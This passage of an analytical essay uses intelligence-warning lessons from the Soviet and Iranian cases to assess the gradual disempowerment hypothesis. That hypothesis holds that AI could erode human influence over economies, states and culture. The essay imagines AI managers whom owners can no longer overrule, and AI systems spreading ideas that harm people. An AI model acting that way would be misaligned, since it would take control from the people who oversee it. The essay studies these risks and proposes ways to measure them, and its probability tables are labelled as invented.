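Part of the explanation may be an assumption that analysts could not easily challenge. According to The Nation's *The Evil Abstraction*, MacEachin recalled that his office had never looked at the Soviet Union as a political entity with internal forces that could bring about broad reform. Even if somebody had held that view, he said, the office could not have published it. A what-if paper might have let analysts raise the possibility, but only if managers had allowed them to publish it.

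The CIA had some of the material for such a paper. By the end of Gorbachev's first year, its analysts had identified his main dilemma, which was that the reforms the country needed would threaten the officials whose support he needed. Thinking backwards from a break-up would have raised further questions, such as how the republics could leave and why the army would let them. This might have helped analysts connect the decline to a possible collapse, though they still would not have known how likely a collapse was.

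Even after a late, specific warning, it remained unclear whether the agencies had succeeded. On 17 August 1991, the day before the plotters acted, Bush read a CIA briefing that linked a possible move by hardliners to the treaty Gorbachev was to sign on 20 August. Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, considered this a serious warning. Bush remembered that it contained no specific information on what might happen or when.

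### The Global Trends reports

*Global Trends* is the American intelligence agencies' longest-running public attempt to follow slow change. The National Intelligence Council published seven editions between 1997 and 2021, about one every four years. Each looked more than a decade ahead at matters such as population, technology and the balance of power, and most included several scenarios.

Before writing *Global Trends 2030* (2012), the council had academics review the first four editions. They found that the earlier editions were right about the direction of major trends, such as China's rise, but tended to underestimate their speed. The reviewers also wanted more attention to crises and sudden breaks. Analysts of the Soviet Union had likewise seen the direction of change more clearly than its pace or outcome.

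The writers also imagined some shocks that later happened. In 2008 they described a pandemic of a new respiratory disease, listed a coronavirus among the possible causes, and thought it might well begin in a crowded area such as parts of China. In a 2017 scenario, a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced travel. Covid-19 showed that these passages had been worth writing, but the writers described many other possibilities too, and readers could not tell from the passages how much to spend on preparing for a pandemic.

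The council's Strategic Futures Group produced the reports. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would close the group as part of a plan to shrink her office. The office said a draft of the next edition had violated tradecraft standards to promote a political agenda. It had not published the draft, so outsiders could not check the accusation. Whatever the draft's merits, the decision shows how vulnerable this kind of work is. To follow a trend for twenty years, an agency must keep the same indicators and preserve its old forecasts through several changes of government, even though the results may seldom seem urgent.

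### What post-mortems leave out

All these histories are weak evidence about methods because reviewers usually examine cases in which an agency missed a danger. The CIA's list of failed assumptions has the same weakness. Devlin and Jervis explained this problem in the Iran study and therefore wanted the agency to study its successes and false alarms in the same way.

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, analysts wrote in national estimates that the Shah of Iran probably could not survive. He outlasted those predictions by many years, which made later analysts slower to believe that he was in danger. A reviewer who looks only at 1978 will conclude that analysts should have worried more and will miss these earlier false alarms.

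Knowing the outcome also changes how the evidence looks. Reviewers can read the important reports in order, without the hundreds of others that arrived on the same days and without a deadline. They may also overrate the judgment of people who turned out to be right. Devlin and Jervis thought that most officials and outsiders who recognised the Shah's weakness early had considered him weak for years, and had probably predicted his fall before and been wrong.

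In an annex on perception, Jervis cites Robert Vansittart, a British official who was right about Hitler in the 1930s but fitted every ambiguous German action into his existing view, just as the supporters of appeasement did. Jervis suggests that people who are wrong may look more stubborn simply because they have more contrary evidence to explain away. If so, reviewers who later compare the reasoning of those who were right and those who were wrong may find little difference in method to learn from.

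An agency could collect better evidence by choosing its cases before it knows how they will end. It could select thirty countries, record the main assumptions and predictions for each, and have analysts use a what-if exercise or a chronology for half of them, chosen at random. Ten years later, reviewers could count the missed changes and false alarms in both groups. Thirty countries would probably include too few upheavals to show whether the techniques help, but the reviewers would have a record of dangers that analysts imagined but that did not occur.

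## Applying the techniques to slow AI-driven shifts in power

Analysts of Iran and the Soviet Union had specific events to warn of, though most did not foresee them. Power can also shift without such an event, as in gradual disempowerment, where people would lose influence without any takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improves only in small steps. This hypothesis is a hard test for structured techniques, which work best when analysts can say exactly what they are looking for.

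### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions serve people, however imperfectly. People steer them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and they also have influence because institutions need them. A government that mistreats its population risks losing workers, taxpayers and eventually soldiers. A company has to pay its staff, who spend their wages on things they want. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear with them.

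AI could weaken people's influence over companies and states. Once machines do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, a firm that insists on human staff or human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in charge of its planning or its army falls behind its rivals. This can happen without anyone intending the overall result. Workers can't achieve much by striking if nobody needs their labor, and people without wages have little to spend, so companies have less reason to make what those people want.

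The precedent for the state is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income instead of taxes on its people and can therefore ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. If it also had automated police and soldiers, it would have less to fear from an uprising. In culture, AI systems could create and pass on ideas that do people no good, and those ideas would no longer die out along with the people they harmed.

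Solving one of these problems can make another worse. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the government for income while it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up anywhere from comfortable but with little say to unable to afford basic necessities. They expect the result to be effectively irreversible.

### Objections

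Most people could lose influence without humanity as a whole losing it. An online critic argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if wages disappear, income will go to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are people. Governments could also tax anything the AI systems earned. The critic therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated among a few people, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals people did not intend.

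The critic also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control. They could ask truthful AI advisers what was happening, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power, even though engineers have solved alignment, are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

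Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial answer by citing an essay by Millidge, who noted that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so the example doesn't show humans losing power. Britain's monarchs are a closer parallel, because ministers still govern in their name. Yet Charles I was executed and James II deposed in open conflict with their opponents, so those losses of power were obvious at the time.

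In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the argument for leaving out this kind of conflict. He objects that in such scenarios every feedback makes matters worse and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people would interpret what was happening to them and organise for or against it, so the process might branch, reverse or change suddenly. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

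Opposition seems likely, but it could fail. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competitors will displace anyone who holds back, which is a reason to expect failure. They do not estimate how strong this competitive pressure is compared with organised resistance, and much of the disagreement depends on that.

The critic also suggests leaving the problem for later, because a slow change gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from better AI. This assumes that people notice the change and agree it is bad. The CIA's analysts had more than a year of reports on Iran's unrest and were still late to notice the change. People may also disagree about what counts as bad. The critic, for example, thinks well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that any assessment of lost influence involves value judgments about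 which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

### How this differs from warning of an event

Most of the cases that intelligence agencies teach involve someone's plan, but gradual disempowerment needs no plan, so there is no order to intercept and no army moving fuel to the border. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. One advantage for analysts is that nobody is hiding the evidence. Governments publish figures on wages and taxes, and companies sometimes let researchers study their records.

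A slow shift in power also has no clear date. Everyone can agree that a monarchy has fallen, but people could argue for years about whether voters still matter. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle decreases in human control might go undetected until people had already given up their authority.

The baseline also drifts. Kulveit and colleagues write that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that a different measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell from 66.2 per cent in late 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026. It has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. An analyst who started work in 2010 would consider normal a level that might have alarmed a colleague in 1960.

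Most of the likely indicators share a cause, since rapid progress in AI could produce lower wages, automated offices and AI-written news at the same time. It could also produce them even if people kept their influence and welcomed the change.

Finally, nobody can score the forecast in time to learn from it. Researchers can test forecasts of events that have dates. BSE Focus' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes a model trained on data from 1989 to 2014, then tested on how well it picked out periods of high risk for coups and other disruptions up to October 2025. Gradual disempowerment has never happened, so there are no past cases for such a test. There may never be a complete one, because *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence that people never again have a realistic means of restoring, and nobody could confirm by any given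 date that the loss was permanent.

### An illustrative exercise

The following what-if exercise is an illustration, and its probabilities are invented. The analytic line is that institutions will adapt to AI because people keep their leverage as workers, taxpayers and voters. The assumed outcome is that in 2045, American elections, markets and courts still run but no longer respond to what most people want.

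As worded, this outcome would include a world in which a few owners and officials get everything they want. The critic predicts that world, and it would call for different remedies, so the exercise also includes the condition that no small group is in control. The outcome also needs a test, such as whether, for ten years, large and lasting shifts in public opinion have had no detectable effect on laws or public spending, and leaders who tried to change course have also failed.

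### Checking four assumptions

The line depends partly on the assumption that states need human labour and the taxes on it. That assumption holds today. The Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President’s Budget in Historical Context* estimates that individual income tax brought in 8.6 per cent of American GDP in fiscal 2026 and payroll taxes 5.7 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for corporate income tax. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Where Does Federal Tax Revenue Come From?*, the share of federal revenue from income and payroll taxes has grown over recent decades, so Washington has so far become more dependent on taxing individuals.

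That could change. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, warns that governments living on AI revenue would lose their incentive to look after citizens. It compares them with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people there live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of comfort without influence, because their governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its people heavily. The assumption is therefore well supported for now, and if it stopped holding, that would be dangerous but would not necessarily overturn the analytic line.

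Another assumption is that human review keeps pace with what AI produces. The best evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company's records up to April 2026. The company's management set a goal of doubling its programmers' output with AI. The share of code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment, instead of just approving the change, fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

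For every 100 code changes at the company in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end of the study. If the shares apply to those totals, the number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, so people did not review less code in total. But the number that nobody looked at rose faster, from 11 to 99.

It isn't clear that this harmed the company. The share of changes that programmers later reversed fell slightly, although He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects. They also chose an unusually enthusiastic firm, which is a poor guide to the average one. But the assumption was false at this company. The line might still hold if automated reviewers are reliable and people can check them.

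The line also requires that people can tell when AI advice fails them. A traveller soon finds out that a train time was wrong, but may never notice that an adviser has changed what they want from life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies such effects in people's real use of chatbots and links them to the larger argument. If teams of people and AI produce work that departs from human values but is cheaper or better than what people produce alone, competition will spread it. The critic expects leaders to ask for truthful advisers, but when building the strongest case for gradual disempowerment, the same critic imagined customers who preferred AI systems that played down uncomfortable facts. An analyst would have to mark this assumption as uncertain.

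The remaining assumption is that people can take back what they have delegated. If the software company wanted its staff to comment on 39 per cent of changes again, they would have to comment on nearly twice as many changes as they do now, at the latest volume. The company could probably hire enough people today, but Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which would make reversal more expensive each year. This assumption is also uncertain, and it matters most because mistakes are much less serious when people can undo them.

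### Three pathways, traced backwards

In the economic pathway, companies in 2045 largely ignore what most people want to buy. For this to happen, consumer spending, now about 70 per cent of American GDP, must have fallen to a small part of total spending. Some years earlier, companies run by AI must have begun to sell mainly to one another, for example by building data centres and power stations for more AI. Before that, most households must have lost their wages without gaining a comparable income from shares or the state. Before that, AI must have become cheaper than people at nearly every job, including the new jobs that automation created.

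The weak step in this scenario is from lost wages to lost control, because the companies still have owners who could demand dividends. For nobody to be in control, the owners must have let AI managers reinvest nearly all the profits for years, perhaps because owners who took money out fell behind, and then found they could no longer stop the managers. Anyone monitoring this pathway should therefore track both wages and who can overrule an AI manager.

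In the governmental pathway, voters in 2045 can elect a new government, but doing so doesn't change policy. Just before that, ministers of every party must have relied on much the same AI systems to draft laws, run departments and judge which policies were feasible. Earlier, the state must have found that it could manage without much public cooperation, because AI companies supplied most of its revenue and machines did most of the work of its police and army. Earlier still, departments must have dismissed the staff who could do the work without AI. An emergency or a contest with another country might have given officials their first reason to skip human review.

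Elections are the difficulty with this pathway. Rulers of oil states can ignore their citizens partly because citizens cannot vote them out. A politician who needs votes has a reason to please people even if they pay no tax, and voters who had lost their jobs would probably support a party that promised to restrict AI. The pathway works only if no party can carry out a real alternative or voters stop demanding one.

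The cultural pathway could explain why they stop. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the entry point for disempowerment, because it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. In 2045, most people must either accept how things are run or be unable to agree on changing it. Before that, AI systems must have supplied most of their news, entertainment and advice, and much of their company. Those systems must have spread ideas that held people's attention or suited AI-run organisations, whether or not they benefited people. At first, people must have chosen the systems freely, which is easy to believe because they are cheap, patient and always available.

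*Memetic Capture* also claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but it cites only a 2014 essay, which is weak support. The critic sees a natural defence, because people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and others will copy those who flourish. This defence should work better against addiction than against a belief that harms everyone equally, which would leave nobody better off to copy.

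Tracing this pathway exposes a flaw in the assumed outcome. If AI changes what most people want, institutions could follow public opinion closely and still have escaped human direction, and the ten-year test would not detect it. An analyst could compare people's views before and after a long discussion without AI, but a difference would not prove that AI had shaped their earlier views, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

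The three pathways can occur together and reinforce one another, so an analyst cannot simply add their probabilities. The exercise instead starts with a 10 per cent probability of gradual disempowerment, set before the stories could inflate the estimate.

### Five indicators and three rival futures

The analyst divides the other 90 per cent among three rival futures. In the first, people keep their influence and most of them benefit from AI (45 per cent). In the second, a few people control the most important institutions (25 per cent). In the third, AI progress stalls (20 per cent). The right-hand columns of the table show an invented probability that each indicator will cross its threshold if that future is unfolding.

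| Indicator | Latest figure | Threshold | Gradual disempowerment | Broad benefit | Concentration of power | Stalled progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of US non-farm business output | 53.0% (third quarter of 2026) | Below 50% on average in 2030 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 15% |
| Growth in US non-farm productivity | 2.1% (year to third quarter of 2026) | Above 3% a year, 2027–2030 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 5% |
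| Growth in real hourly compensation | 1.0% (year to third quarter of 2026) | Below 0.5% a year, 2027–2030 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| US corporate income tax compared with payroll tax | 21% (fiscal 2026, estimated) | Above 50% in fiscal 2030 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Code changes with a written human comment | About 21% (one company, to April 2026) | Below 10% at most of 20 large software firms in 2030 | 80% | 60% | 80% | 30% |

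The first three figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The 50 per cent threshold for labour's share lies between two projections for 2030. The share has fallen by about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1960, and at that pace it would be a little over 52 per cent. But in the latest year it fell by 1.6 per cent of its value, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a series in an online database of economic statistics. If it kept falling at that rate, it would be just under 50 per cent.

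A threshold also needs a rule for revised data. GDN Online reported labour's share in the second quarter of 2026 as 52.9 per cent, and a Bureau of Labor Statistics release put it at 52.8 per cent. Each was a record low at the time. In November the bureau revised its figures back to 2021 and reported that the third quarter's 53.0 per cent was the lowest on record, so the revised second-quarter figure cannot be lower than 53.0. An analyst with an alarm set for any figure below 53 per cent would have raised it and then had to withdraw it. For 2030, the exercise uses the figure published after the first annual revision.

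Even a clear fall in labour's share could have causes other than AI. GDN Online attributes its long decline to weaker unions and globalisation, among other causes. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI. If he is right, the record low is weak evidence about AI's effects.

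Pay is an even less reliable sign. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Healthy pay growth in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence against disempowerment, which is why the table gives pay only a 40 per cent chance of crossing that threshold if disempowerment is happening.

The tax indicator is ambiguous, because a government that taxed AI companies heavily might be on its way to ignoring its citizens or might be sharing the gains with them. Corporate taxes were already high in fiscal 1962, when they brought in 3.5 per cent of GDP and the United States plainly depended on its workers.

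If labour's share crosses its threshold, the probability of gradual disempowerment rises from 10 to about 15 per cent. If all five indicators cross theirs, it rises to 31 per cent, but only if the analyst treats them as independent, which they are not. Labour's share falls when pay grows more slowly than productivity, so if the pay and productivity indicators cross their thresholds, labour's share will almost certainly fall below 50 per cent too. Rapid AI progress could also explain most of the other crossings. If the analyst could infer from all five only that progress had not stalled, the probability would rise to just 12.5 per cent.

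The table is worst at separating gradual disempowerment from concentration of power. Their columns differ only on tax, where the analyst has guessed that a powerful few would keep their own taxes low.

### Scenarios and indexes that already exist

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) contains a scenario set around 2049 that closely resembles the assumed outcome. Elections still take place, but representatives merely ratify what algorithms recommend. Governments keep rushing to handle visible crises and neglect the slower erosion of people's economic role. This is a plausible reason for inaction, but the scenario runs forwards in time and treats the decline as unstoppable, so readers can easily miss the points at which voters or owners might have stopped it.

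*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* includes a flowchart in which capable AI spreads, displaces people from their jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. Each step is clear enough to check. The last step has the same weakness as the economic pathway, because lost wages lead to poverty only if people get no adequate income from capital or the state.

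Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that would be more informative than those in the table, including AI's own share of GDP, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. They list the critical thresholds as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that methods like time-series forecasting might detect disempowerment early, once researchers have defined it more clearly.

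The most developed index covers a related danger, that AI will push countries towards authoritarian rule. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, scored 27 countries on how well protected they are against this. The scores combined 29 AI-specific indicators with 88 on the general health of democracy, grouped under economic inequality, the information environment, elite defection, state capacity and polarisation. They ranged from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark, and all the top ten countries were liberal democracies.

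Those scores depend partly on how the developers combined the indicators. New Zealand ranks tenth with a simple average of the five groups but nineteenth with a geometric mean, which penalises a country more for one weak area. The developers acknowledge that their framework deals with politicians who exploit AI, while gradual disempowerment could change a democratic culture without anyone intending it. Three quarters of the indicators measure general democratic health, so a country whose elections ran smoothly but mattered less each year might keep a high score.

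Lists of warning signs for ordinary authoritarianism have the same limitation. The Steady State's *Indicators Of Authoritarian Drift* covers slow and often lawful steps that undermine democratic institutions, and warns that no sign is predictive by itself. Its approach is suited to detecting a leader who weakens the courts, but in the assumed outcome of 2045 nobody has attacked them.

### What the exercise yielded

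The exercise gives little reason to move far from the original guess of 10 per cent. It was more useful for identifying what to measure. Each pathway contains a step that its supporters need to explain: why owners could not overrule their AI managers, why no party could carry out an alternative, and how to tell when AI has changed what people want. None of the five indicators measures any of these directly.

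The check on reversibility suggests a better indicator. Once a year, a government department could choose some of its AI systems at random, switch them off for a week and publish how well its staff coped. It could also record who tried to overturn a system's decisions and whether they succeeded. If voters and their representatives usually succeed, people still have influence. If only a few senior officials or owners do, power has become concentrated. If nobody does, the assumed outcome is much closer. These results would help analysts distinguish between futures with similar wage and tax figures.

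The lack of an adversary mattered little because so much of the evidence is public. Fixed thresholds dealt with most of the drift in the baseline, provided that analysts keep the old thresholds and decide in advance which revision counts. Analysts could partly make up for the missing date by writing down what should happen if their own view is right, as Devlin and Jervis recommended after Iran. For example, if institutions adapt, a software company that suffers a serious failure in code nobody reviewed should have more human review two years later. Several failures with no such response would count against the view that institutions adapt.

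The exercise did not overcome the shared cause, because nearly all the available figures follow the progress of AI. An analyst who watched them closely would learn that AI was changing the economy, but not who was in charge. The exercise also left the main forecast impossible to score. In 2031 someone could check whether labour's share had fallen below 50 per cent and whether programmers still commented on one another's code. A good record on those questions would show skill at forecasting wages and office habits, which may have little to do with judging whether people will still be able to change course in 2045.
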